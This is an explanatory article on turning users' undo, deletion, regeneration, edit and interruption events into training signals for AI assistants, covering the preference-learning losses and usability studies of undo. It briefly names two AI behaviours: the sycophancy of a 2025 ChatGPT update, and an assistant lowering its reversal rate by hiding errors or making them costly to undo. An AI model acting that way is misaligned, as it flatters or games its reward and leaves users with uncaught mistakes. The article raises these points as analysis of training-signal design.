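# Undo, deletion, regeneration and later regret as training feedback for AI assistants

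## What counts as a reversal signal

A reversal signal is a logged act by which a user takes back, replaces or disowns something that an AI assistant produced or did. Examples include undoing an assistant's change to a document, deleting its message, asking for a different answer, restoring an earlier version of a program, and saying months later that its advice was a mistake. Developers already train assistants on people's opinions of their output, and a reversal looks like an easily collected opinion, and a sincere one, since the user took some trouble to reject the output. Its usefulness as feedback depends on how often reversals reflect what users think of the output.

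Suppose a person writing in Microsoft Word asks Copilot, its built-in assistant, to rewrite a paragraph. According to Microsoft's *Edit content and rewrite*, the user reviews the result and then chooses Replace to use the new text, Insert below to keep both versions, or Regenerate to get another version. This user chooses Replace, rereads the page and, twenty seconds later, presses undo, which restores the old paragraph.

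A log of this episode could record the request, the replacement, the undo and the twenty seconds between them without including the text of either paragraph. Microsoft collects diagnostic events from the use of Copilot and Office, partly to improve the products, but states that the diagnostic data from Office software on a user's device does not include the content of the user's files. Even a log with both texts would not include the reason for the undo. The rewrite may have introduced an error or had the wrong tone for the document, or the user may have only wanted another look at the original before pressing redo. The user may also have had in mind a third version, better than either, which the log would not contain.

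### How assistants learn from feedback

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Human judgement mostly enters afterwards, when developers turn the model into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Cooper and Zafiroglu explain in *Constraining Participation* (2024) that it begins with the model writing two responses to the same prompt and a human rater deciding which is better according to set criteria. The two responses, with one marked as preferred, form a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how a person would judge unrated responses. The assistant then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

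The usual mathematics behind the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training moves the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that raters made. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a verdict on a single response does not fit into it directly.

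A later method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, write its loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ as

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

averaged over all pairs. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, and β scales the margin between the two responses. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the frozen model as the baseline for both.

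Verdicts on single responses need a different training method, such as the one Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They used the heart reactions that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They labelled a million responses 1 if they had received a heart and 0 if they had not, then trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from the response and the conversation before it. They used that estimate to train the assistant, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline but scored somewhat lower on measured helpfulness. A developer could instead label responses "reversed" or "not reversed" and reward the assistant for a low probability of reversal.

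Users give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating, to evaluate a response. Implicit feedback is evidence of a user's preferences drawn from ordinary behaviour rather than requested ratings. Han and colleagues call heart reactions implicit, but they are closer to ratings, because someone who holds a finger on a message and picks a heart is deliberately judging it. Undo is a clearer case of implicit feedback, because the user is trying to get the old paragraph back, not to tell the developer anything.

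### Why developers want behavioural signals

Few users rate an assistant's responses. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers who used a chat assistant inside Google's own programming environment. About 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At Meta, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), a study of the Asta tools for searching and summarising scientific papers, puts the figure at under 2% of generated reports. Wang and colleagues, who did not measure the rate themselves, say that 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback and that those users often hold extreme opinions.

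Poor design is one reason users rarely give feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed the feedback tools in 32 products and found entry points that were hard to find, unclear wording and little attention to what the user gains by answering. Even with better design, though, giving a rating would still interrupt whatever the person was doing.

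Behavioural signals can be collected without interrupting the user. Search engines and recommender systems have long learned from clicks, as Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. In the Asta study, users clicked links in at least 15% of the reports from its paper-finding tool. An ordinary chat answer offers much less to click on, so Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of paid participants as they compared pairs of answers. Reward models that had only the text predicted the participants' choices about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the behavioural data raised this to 64%, which still leaves more than a third of choices wrongly predicted.

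Users express dissatisfaction with AI assistants more often than satisfaction. Wang and colleagues report expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations and satisfaction in 5%. Nam and colleagues found a larger imbalance at Google, where about 7% of all turns had a negative tone and about 1% a positive one. They suggest this is because a user who wants a better answer has to say what was wrong, while a satisfied user can just leave.

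Such data are free to collect, but each act still has to be interpreted, and both projects used a language model to do this. At Google, the model's labels matched those of human readers on 75% of a hand-checked sample. Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Explicit ratings have the same weakness. Frik and colleagues recall the 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering; OpenAI said that an additional reward signal, based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was one of the contributing factors.

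### Kinds of reversal

The acts that count as reversals have little in common except that the user takes something back. The table compares what each one offers as training feedback. Its last column gives an example of a false alarm, in which the user reverses something without being dissatisfied with what the assistant did.

| Signal | What the user rejects | Does it reveal a preferred alternative? | How soon it comes | One innocent reason |
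|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | The assistant's latest change | Only the earlier state, which may not be what the user wanted either | Seconds to minutes | Comparing the old version with the new |
| Deletion | A message, passage or file | No | Seconds to months | Tidying up, after copying out the useful part |
| Regeneration | Possibly the whole answer | Partly: a second answer exists, but the user may like it less | Seconds to minutes | Curiosity about what else the assistant might offer |
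| Edit | The parts that the user changes | Yes, in the user's own words | Minutes to days | Adding a fact that the assistant had no way to know |
| Interruption | An action still under way | Not unless the user adds an instruction | During the action | Remembering a detail missing from the request |
| Revert of saved work | A batch of changes, perhaps including the user's own | The earlier version | Minutes to months | A change of plan for the whole project |
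| Later statement of regret | Advice or an action, judged by its consequences | Sometimes, if the person says what they should have done | Days to years | Sound advice followed by bad luck |

It matters a great deal for training whether a reversal reveals an alternative, because a preference pair needs two outputs for the same request. Undo in the Word example provides only one output, along with the text the user had before asking. Regeneration provides two outputs but does not establish which is better, since the user may go back to the first. Cooper and Zafiroglu show that in May 2023 the ChatGPT interface addressed this by letting users mark a regenerated response as better, worse or the same. That rating is explicit feedback, but the request to regenerate is a reversal signal even if the user gives no rating.

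The scope of a rejection can be just as unclear. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can later rewind the files, the conversation, or both to that point. Someone who restores the files but keeps the conversation has rejected the changes but may still like the plan behind them. Rewinding also does not restore files that the agent altered through shell commands, which are typed instructions that run programs. A user who regrets such a change has to repair it by other means, so that regret can't be expressed as a rewind.

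In chat, people often reject an answer in words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative follow-ups into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something missing. Telling the assistant that it was wrong rejects the answer and counts as a reversal, whereas asking it to label the y-axis of a plot, one of their examples, keeps the answer and builds on it. Other follow-ups fall in between. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The user rejects that recipe, but the next person to ask for pasta may be happy with it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model judge which pieces of negative feedback should apply to everyone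 asking the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the 165 verdicts checked.

A later reversal can reflect more of an action's consequences, but it is harder to trace to that action. An undo twenty seconds after a rewrite is easy to connect with it, but reflects only what the user could see on the page by then. Someone who took an assistant's advice about a lease may need a year to find out whether it was good, and by then other people and events will have affected the outcome. Developers therefore have to choose an observation window, the period after an action in which they record a reversal and attribute it to that action. A window long enough to cover the lease will also include reverts that have more to do with a change of plan than with the assistant's work.

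### Three senses of regret

Felt regret is the user's wish that the assistant had not done what it did, whether or not they act on that wish. A reversal is a logged event that may or may not express it. In machine learning, "regret" also names a technical quantity distinct from both.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of regret without reversal. The study asked 1,058 people to chat with an assistant about tasks of their own choosing and to note privately, as they went along, what they thought of its replies. One participant, an anxious and inexperienced traveller preparing to go abroad for a conference, received a standard checklist. The participant privately noted that it was generic and overlooked the conference, but the next message simply asked for a structured breakdown, so the conversation would look normal to anyone reading the log.

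Participants often left their dissatisfaction out of their messages. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the private notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations, and participants mostly went on extending the task whatever their reaction. A disappointing checklist is a minor regret, and the researchers acknowledge that writing down one's thoughts may sharpen them. Even so, a developer with only the messages would have missed more than half of the dissatisfaction that people were willing to report. Whether dissatisfaction leads to a reversal also depends on whether the user notices the problem in time and how hard the action is to undo.

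Developers often undo an AI assistant's work without regretting it. Anthropic lists "exploring alternatives" among the common uses of checkpoints in Claude Code, along with recovering from mistakes. A developer might have the agent build a feature one way, rewind, have it built another way, and choose the second version after comparing them. The developer planned the first attempt and was glad to have seen it, but the rewind looks the same in the log as one made after a bug.

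The technical sense belongs to the theory of sequential decisions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and regret is the shortfall in reward against the best available policy. If that policy earns μ* per round on average, and the system earns r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T, its regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = T·μ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

usually taken as an expected value. Suppose an assistant can rewrite paragraphs lightly or heavily, and that users are content with 80% of light rewrites and 60% of heavy ones. If it rewrites heavily 30 times in 100, its expected regret is 30 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 6 contented users. Had it always rewritten lightly, its regret would be zero, and some 20 people in 100 would still wish that it had left their paragraph alone. The shortfall can also be large while nobody feels any regret, if users are content with what they get and never see the better rewrite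 they could have had.

The result of that calculation depends on the choice of reward. In the example, the reward was user satisfaction, which no log records. A developer who has only the log might set the reward to 1 whenever no reversal follows. The policy with zero regret is then the one with the fewest reversals, whether users like its rewrites or don't notice what it changed.

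## How a reversal becomes training data

A log entry such as "undo, twenty seconds after Replace" cannot train a model by itself. A developer first has to decide what the user rejected and what, if anything, the user preferred, and then encode that decision for a loss function, which determines how far each example moves the model's weights. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team extracted training signals for programming agents from users' comments and behaviour, and measured gains on five internal benchmarks, including 13.3 percentage points on one. The paper describes users as the most faithful judges of an agent's work because the agent has to fulfil their intention.

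### The label from each kind of reversal

Of the reversals, an edit yields the most training data. If an assistant drafts "The meeting is on Tuesday at 3 pm in Room 4" and the user changes Tuesday to Thursday before sending it, the developer can record a preference pair, with the edited text preferred to the original. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that the same entry supports two other labels. The edited text can serve as a model answer for the assistant to imitate, and the amount of editing can serve as a penalty for reinforcement learning to reduce. They measure the penalty by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the draft. Here the user replaced one word of eleven, so the penalty is 0.09. Rewording half the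 sentence for style would produce a far higher penalty, although only the wrong day would make people miss the meeting.

Training an assistant to imitate edited drafts works best when users' edits bring the text close to the ideal. If users fix one thing and leave the rest, the assistant will learn to reproduce the remaining faults. Training it to prefer the edited draft to the original is safer in that case, because this requires only that the edit improved the text.

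Regeneration yields a preference pair only if the user then chooses one of the answers. Suppose a user asks for a birthday toast, gets answer A, and regenerates it to get answer B. If the user copies B or continues the conversation from it, the developer can record B as preferred over A. If the user switches back to A and continues from there, the developer can record A over B. If the user closes the window after reading B, the log doesn't show which answer they preferred. A developer who always marked the latest answer as preferred would record a false pair every time a user went back to the first.

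When a user undoes an assistant's change, they choose the earlier version of the document over the changed one. But the earlier version doesn't answer the user's request. In the Word example, using the old paragraph as the preferred output would train the assistant to return text unchanged when people ask for a rewrite. The comparison suits an assistant that decides when to step in, because leaving the document alone is one of its possible actions. For an assistant that acts only on request, the undo is closer to a single label marking the rewrite as bad.

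A deletion gives at most a lone negative: one output, marked bad, with nothing to set against it.

### From label to weight update

For pairs, the reward model's loss comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by maximum likelihood. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which, for a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, amounts to minimising

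−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

averaged over all pairs. If the reward model scores both outputs equally, a pair contributes a loss of 0.69. If the preferred output is already two points ahead, the loss is 0.13, and if it is two points behind, 2.13.

The slope of this loss determines how hard each pair pushes the two scores apart. It equals the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rejected response, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the preferred response leads by two points and 0.88 when it trails by two. Pairs that contradict the current scores therefore cause the largest updates. This helps when the label is right, but a wrong label does more damage the better the reward model already is. If the model scores a good rewrite well above the original, and a user undoes that rewrite just to look at the old wording, the mistaken pair gets nearly the largest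 possible push.

DPO's loss has the same form, but it adjusts the assistant's probabilities directly. Modestly better labels can make a large difference by this stage. When Chang and colleagues added mouse and gaze data to their reward model and then applied DPO to eight language models, the relative improvement in response quality nearly tripled.

The Bradley–Terry formula describes a judge comparing two given items. In an edit pair, by contrast, the model wrote one text and the user wrote the other. Misra and colleagues work out when the formula still holds. Let e(A→B) be the probability that a user who receives text A turns it into text B, and let π* be the ideal assistant, which keeps expected editing low without straying far from the original model. Their condition, which they call the balance equation, is

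e(A→B) / e(B→A) = π*(B|x) / π*(A|x).

If the ideal assistant would be four times as likely to write B as A, users must be four times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. A pair containing A and B arises when the model writes A and the user changes it to B, or the reverse. Comparing the probabilities of these two histories gives the Bradley–Terry formula, with a lower expected editing cost in place of a higher score. The condition is hard to meet because users who seldom check dates will seldom change Tuesday to Thursday, however much they would prefer the right day, so the ratio of these edits to the reverse edits comes out too small.

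A lone negative needs a different loss. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based theirs on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who modelled how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. Let r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the frozen reference model. The loss on one example is

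λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the response is good,

λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if the response is bad.

The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen one. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. Using z₀ prevents the model from reducing the loss on good examples by raising the rewards of all answers at once, because z₀ would rise too. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count.

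For a deleted message with β = λ_U = 1 and z₀ = 0, the loss is 0.5 if the model is as likely to write the message as it was before training, and 0.33 once training has halved that likelihood. The probability taken from the deleted message has to go to other messages, but the label, unlike an edit pair, contains no information about which ones.

Reversals are usually much rarer than non-reversals, and KTO can handle this imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the total weight of the good examples (λ_D times their number) is 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones (λ_U times their number). With 9,000 good labels, 1,000 bad ones and λ_D at 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9. They tested the opposite imbalance by discarding up to 90% of the good examples, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model still outperformed one trained with DPO. However, most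 of their labels came from splitting existing preference pairs, so their "bad" responses had lost a comparison, unlike a response that somebody deleted while tidying up.

KTO also gives suspicious labels less weight. Its slope is greatest when β(r − z₀) is near zero and falls towards zero on either side. At a distance of 4, the slope is 0.018, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss has a slope of magnitude 0.98 for a pair with a four-point deficit. A complaint about a response that the model strongly favours therefore has little effect under KTO, whether the complaint is mistaken or justified. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of ignoring examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and they expect DPO to do better when pairs contain little noise.

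### A reversal as a noisy choice

Both losses start from a label that somebody has already assigned. Jeon, Milli and Dragan offer a way to work back from the act to the preference in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which deals with robots that learn from human behaviour. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody laid the options out. The analyst lists what the person could have done, works out what robot behaviour would follow from each option, and assumes that people choose better outcomes more often but not always:

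P(choose a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·R(b)).

R(a) is how valuable the results of option a are to the person, and the sum runs over all the options. β now measures how reliably people choose the better option. When it is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options the formula becomes σ(β(R(a) − R(b))), which is the Bradley–Terry model again.

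Of the kinds of feedback that Jeon and colleagues analyse, switching off a robot is the clearest parallel to undo. If the person presses the off button, the robot stops where it is and stands still. If the person does nothing, it completes its planned movement. Pressing the button is therefore treated as a comparison between the interrupted movement and the completed one, which never took place. Jeon and colleagues also cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations, so they interpret a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. A deletion may likewise be a comparison with a message that the user had hoped for and the log does not contain.

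They also warn that an analyst can guess wrongly which options a user was choosing from. If the Word user chose undo over editing the rewrite or asking for another, they may have seen little in it worth keeping. Jeon and colleagues call this choice among forms of feedback "meta-choice" and treat it as further evidence. But choosing undo over regenerating is evidence of a preference only if the user knew about the Regenerate button.

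The same reasoning gives a simple model of reversals. Let h be how much worse it is for the user to keep the assistant's action than to have it gone, and let c be the reversal cost, meaning the time, effort, embarrassment or loss involved in taking it back. Keeping the action has value −h and reversing it has value −c, so a user who is aware of the action reverses it with probability σ(β(h − c)). Users can make that choice only if they notice what the assistant did while they can still reverse it, which happens with noticing probability q. Adding a base rate f of false alarms gives

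P(reversal) = q × σ(β(h − c)) + f.

The numbers in this example are invented, not fitted to logs. Here c is 1, f is 0, and a writing assistant takes three separate actions. It gets a figure wrong deep inside a report, writes an awkward heading, and makes a harmless change to the opening line.

| Action | h | q | Reversal rate, β = 1 | Reversal rate, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hidden error | 3 | 0.3 | 26% | 30% |
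| Small visible flaw | 0.5 | 0.9 | 34% | 16% |
| Harmless visible change | 0 | 0.9 | 24% | 4% |

When β is 1, users reverse the awkward heading more often than the wrong figure, so the less serious error looks worse. They reverse the wrong figure about as often as the harmless change. A developer who forgot that users can miss errors, and so set q to 1 when solving the formula for h, would get about 0.3 for the heading and about zero for the figure.

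When users are more decisive, reversal rates put these three actions in the right order, as the last column shows, but the rates can still mislead. Users never reverse the hidden error more than 30% of the time, however large β is, because 70% of them don't see it. A visible flaw with h equal to 1 is only a third as harmful, yet its reversal rate is 45% at every value of β. The reversal cost also distorts the rate. If repairing the wrong figure meant redoing an afternoon's work, and c rose to 3, its reversal rate would drop to 15% with no change in the harm. An assistant trained on the raw rate can therefore gain by lowering q or raising c as well as by lowering h.

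### Why no reversal is not approval

Users don't reverse most of what an assistant does. Labeling all of it good would provide many of the good examples that KTO requires without extra labeling work, but some of it may be output the user never looked at. The editing cost used by Misra and colleagues has the same problem, because an unedited draft gets a value of zero whether the user liked it or never opened it.

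The absence of a reversal is weak evidence that an action was correct. Suppose 5% of an assistant's actions are serious hidden errors and the rest are harmless visible changes. With the illustrative numbers, errors make up 4.9% of unreversed actions when β is 1 and 3.7% when β is 3. Treating all unreversed actions as approved would label about 70 to 74 of every 100 serious errors as good. The Qwen Team makes the general point that undeserved rewards reinforce incorrect behaviour, just as undeserved penalties discourage correct behaviour.

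Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, analyse the same problem for a positive signal, copying. In their model a copy occurs only if the user likes the response and also takes the trouble to act:

copy = preference × action,

where each factor is 0 or 1. This gives four groups of users. Those who like the response and act on it show up in the log as copies. The log does not distinguish the other three: people who like the response and do nothing, people who dislike it and do nothing, and people who would have copied a good response but did not get one. A missing copy is therefore no proof of dislike. The Meta study of heart reactions had this weakness, since it counted every missing heart as a negative.

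Unlike copying data, which lacks definite negatives, reversal data lacks definite positives. A developer can't assume that the missing labels average out, because people's tendency to act varies with the kind of response. Wang and colleagues give the example that people copy factual answers into their notes but rarely copy replies in open conversation, however much they like them. Similarly, people probably undo more in a document they are about to send than in a private draft. If a developer counted every unreversed action as good, the assistant would seem to write better private drafts than documents for sending, even if it wrote both equally well. Wang and colleagues handle such differences in behaviour by estimating preference and the tendency to act separately. The simplest precaution is to leave unreversed actions unlabelled and take good examples from acts that express a choice, such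 as keeping a second answer after comparing it with the first.

### Learning from edits that only improve

Coactive learning uses edits by assuming only that, on average, the user's edited version is better than the assistant's draft by the user's own standards. It does not assume that an edited text is ideal or that an unedited one is good. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended this older idea to language models. People fix what bothers them and rarely go on to produce the best possible text, so coactive learning requires much less of the data than imitation does.

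Their measure of feedback quality is the fraction α of the possible improvement that the user achieves. If a draft is worth 4 to the user, the best text would be worth 10 and the edited version is worth 7, then α is 0.5. To allow for mistakes, the definition includes a slack term ξ for each edit:

R(edit) − R(draft) ≥ α [R(best) − R(draft)] − ξ.

A large ξ can account for even an edit that made the text worse. Tucker and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, which here means the average shortfall from the best text. The limit is the average slack ξ plus the average error of the method that learns from the pairs, all divided by α. Slight edits are therefore usable, but the same slack and error give a limit ten times as high at α = 0.1 as at α = 1.

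The algorithm, CoRLL, repeatedly produces a draft, observes the edited version, and stores the pair with the edit marked as preferred. It periodically adjusts the model with DPO. Tucker and colleagues tested it with simulated users because real ones would have been too expensive. In one test, another language model wrote several alternatives, and the program used the first that scored higher than the draft as the edit. In another, that model rewrote only the last few tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The assistant learned even when only the last five tokens of each summary were rewritten.

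They also let the simulated user make mistakes. By late in training, over 35% of the pairs in the summarising task and over 45% in a general assistant task ranked the worse text higher. The assistant still improved, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, the same rate as with error-free edits. The rate was 56% after training on error-free comparisons between two of the model's own summaries. One advantage of edits is that the user supplies text the model might never have generated.

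The mistakes in these tests were mild, however, because they occurred when no alternative improved on the draft, and the simulated user then submitted the best alternative. Human users may repeatedly overlook the same kind of error or put the same misconception into every text. Such consistent errors would make learning harder than mistaken choices between texts of similar quality. The treatment of unedited drafts carries over more easily to real users. When the simulated user could not improve on a draft, CoRLL normally made no update, so leaving a draft alone counted neither for nor against it.

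### Takeovers as penalties

An interruption stops an action before it is complete, so there may be no finished output to compare with another. Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (*RLIF*; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a method from robotics, doesn't need such a comparison. It gives a robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a human takes over and 0 for every other step. From these rewards, the robot learns to avoid earlier situations that tend to end in a takeover.

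The usual alternative, a family of methods called DAgger, has the robot imitate what the human did after taking over, which limits it to the human's skill. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, when it should have learned not to get so close. People can often see that something is going wrong even if they can't do the task well themselves, and RLIF only requires them to see the problem.

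The results support this, at least when the interventions come at the right moments. On a simulated two-legged walker, with scores scaled so that a good reference controller scored 100, RLIF reached 103 and DAgger reached 12 with a simulated operator of about level 20. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after six rounds of training that took 20 minutes in all. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth with 95% success.

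RLIF assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot is doing badly. The simulated operator compared the robot's next action with its own, using a separate estimate of how good each was. If its own action was better by more than a set margin, it intervened, for example, 95% of the time, and otherwise 5% of the time. When Luo and colleagues made interventions happen at random moments instead, the average score on a task where a robotic hand had to turn a pen fell from 78 to 35. The hand scored 54 by copying demonstrations without any interventions. Performance also declined when the operator's estimates were less accurate. The proof that RLIF should do at least as well as DAgger also depends on the assumption that people intervene more often when the robot is doing badly.

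In the reversal formula, this operator has a q of about 0.95, a false-alarm rate of about 0.05 and a fixed margin as c. These favourable conditions resemble those of a programmer who watches an agent work and checks each command before it runs. A programmer who asks for a finished feature and skims the result an hour later has a much lower q, so a penalty based on that person's interruptions would miss most of the steps that should be penalised.

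## What undo and delete events turn out to mean

If developers penalise an assistant for every undo or deletion, the effect on its training depends on how many of them come from dissatisfaction with its work. The reversal formula accounts for the others with the false-alarm rate f, which logs don't record. To estimate f, researchers have to ask the people who made the reversals, or get an independent judgement of what they reversed. Researchers did this with drawing and photo-editing software years before chat assistants were common, and others have since studied deleted social media posts.

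### Asking people why they pressed undo

The most detailed study of undo comes from usability testing, in which developers watch people use a program to find where its design causes trouble. *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (Akers, Simpson and colleagues, 2009) examined whether undo events could be used to locate the trouble automatically, so that nobody would have to watch whole sessions. Its 35 participants, who ranged from complete beginners to professional modellers, used Google SketchUp, a 3D modelling program.

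Each participant had 15 minutes to reproduce a picture of either a bridge or a furnished room. The computer logged every use of undo and the erase tool, and participants could press a "Report an Issue" button when they had difficulty. Afterwards, the researchers' software cut a clip of about 20 seconds from the screen recording around each event. Participants watched their clips with a partner, explained what they had been thinking and doing, and said whether SketchUp had surprised them. If they had undone or erased something without reporting a problem, they also had to say why.

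In *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications*, Akers, Jeffries and colleagues (2012) collected 139 undo episodes, 113 erase episodes and 101 self-reports. They dropped 29 of these 353 episodes because the evidence was unclear or the participant could not remember what had happened. They judged 64 of the remaining 324 to be false alarms, with no identifiable problem. Of these, 63 came from the 103 usable erase episodes, and the other was an accidental press of the report button. None of the 129 usable undo episodes was a false alarm.

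The false alarms had two causes. SketchUp sometimes leaves extra edges as a model takes shape, and some participants erased them to make the model look better. Others drew temporary lines to help them align parts of the model, then erased the lines afterward. They couldn't have used undo for this, because it would have reversed the alignment before removing the line. Akers and colleagues expect undo and erase to differ in the same way in other programs. A user might likewise ask an assistant for an outline, write an essay from it and then delete the outline, so the deletion doesn't show that the outline was bad.

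The researchers sorted the difficulties they saw into 95 distinct usability problems, and three raters scored each one for severity. Undo and erase episodes together revealed 74 of the 95, including 23 of the 25 severe ones. Self-reports revealed 22 of the severe ones. These figures somewhat overstate how well undo detects problems, because a problem counted as found if it appeared anywhere in one participant's clip, and nearly a fifth of the recorded instances had nothing to do with the undo. People tend to press undo while they are having several difficulties at once, which helps an evaluator looking for problems in general. A training label, however, must apply to one particular output, and the undo may have followed from something else.

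Participants often did not report the problems that led them to undo or erase. They explained why in 52 cases. In 30 of these, they said they had blamed themselves rather than SketchUp, although the researchers had repeatedly told them to disregard whose fault it was. In 16 they had thought the problem too minor, and in 6 they had forgotten to report it. Undo events can therefore reveal difficulties that people might not mention in a rating.

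But self-blame also shows that usability problems cover more than dissatisfaction with an assistant. A usability tester has reason to count a user's slip, because a better design might have prevented it. Undo produced no false alarms, which means that every usable undo episode involved some difficulty, whoever caused it. Suppose a Word user selects the wrong paragraph, asks Copilot to shorten it and then presses undo. Akers and colleagues might well have counted this as a problem with the interface. But the undo could be a false alarm if it were used to label the shortened text as bad, because Copilot may have done what the user asked and done it well.

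### The effect of fixed goals

The researchers also designed the tasks to give participants little reason to change their minds. The picture specified what to build, down to the height of the doorway. Akers and colleagues explain that if participants had chosen their own goals, many undo and erase operations could have reflected a change of goal. Participants also watched training videos and had ten minutes to play with the program beforehand, so most had less need to experiment during the task.

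An assistant's log has neither safeguard. People often ask for a rewrite to help them decide what they want, and they may undo a good one because it made them realise that the paragraph should be cut. They use undo to explore, much as they use regeneration. Akers and colleagues recommend against extending their conclusions to other experimental settings, and consider it even more of a stretch to apply them to natural settings, where people don't know they are being studied.

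The 2012 paper reports a second experiment, in which 24 people retouched photographs in Adobe Photoshop. Of the 102 usable undo episodes, 5 were false alarms. In two, participants were trying out features to see what they did. In a third, a participant had cleared a selection to see the picture better and then used undo to restore it, much as the Word user might undo a rewrite to see the original again. Another occurred when a participant hurried on after being told to stop, and the last was caused by a fault involving the report button. No one in either experiment used undo to compare design alternatives, which Akers and colleagues think was because the goals were precise.

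These percentages are shares of reversals, whereas f is a share of all the assistant's actions. If users undo 5% of an assistant's changes, and 5% of those undos are false alarms, f is 0.25%. If 61% are false alarms, as with SketchUp's eraser, f is about 3%. Users would then reverse about 3 of every 100 changes for reasons that no improvement in the assistant could remove. A model trained to push the rate lower than that could do so only by discouraging harmless reversals.

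### What an undo leaves out

Even when an undo follows a problem, it reveals little about what the problem was. In an earlier trial with 54 SketchUp users, Akers and colleagues showed two of the program's designers the clips without any commentary. In nearly half of the episodes, there seemed to be a problem but it was unclear what it was. The researchers then asked participants to think aloud as they worked, but participants often forgot to speak or spoke only in fragments. When participants answered questions alone at the computer afterwards, their comments were abrupt and not much better. The explanations became useful only when participants talked to a partner, even though the partner rarely asked anything.

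A developer reading an assistant's log has less information than those designers, who could watch the screen and knew what each person was trying to build. A language model could guess the reason for each undo from the text before and after it, but the designers often could not make that kind of guess even with more information. If a user undoes a rewrite because of its tone and the developer's system attributes the undo to its length, training will teach the assistant to write shorter paragraphs in the same unwelcome tone.

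Undo also misses some kinds of failure almost entirely. Akers and colleagues compared their Photoshop results with conventional testing, in which a moderator sat with each of 24 other participants and asked them to think aloud. Of the 106 problems the researchers could classify, 61 appeared only in the moderated sessions, 32 only in the undo episodes and 13 in both. These totals are not directly comparable, because the moderated participants had 25 minutes for the task instead of 15. But undo was also much less effective at finding cases in which people could not locate a feature, and it found none in which they could not work out an overall approach.

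People in these situations tend to search through menus or stop to think, and neither leaves anything to undo. An assistant's omissions often don't either. If it summarises a contract and omits the penalty clause, the user may see a clear, accurate summary and no reason to undo it. In the reversal formula, the noticing probability q is low for omissions because the missing material is not on the page. A model trained on undo would therefore get more correction for adding something unwanted than for leaving out something important.

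### What people delete

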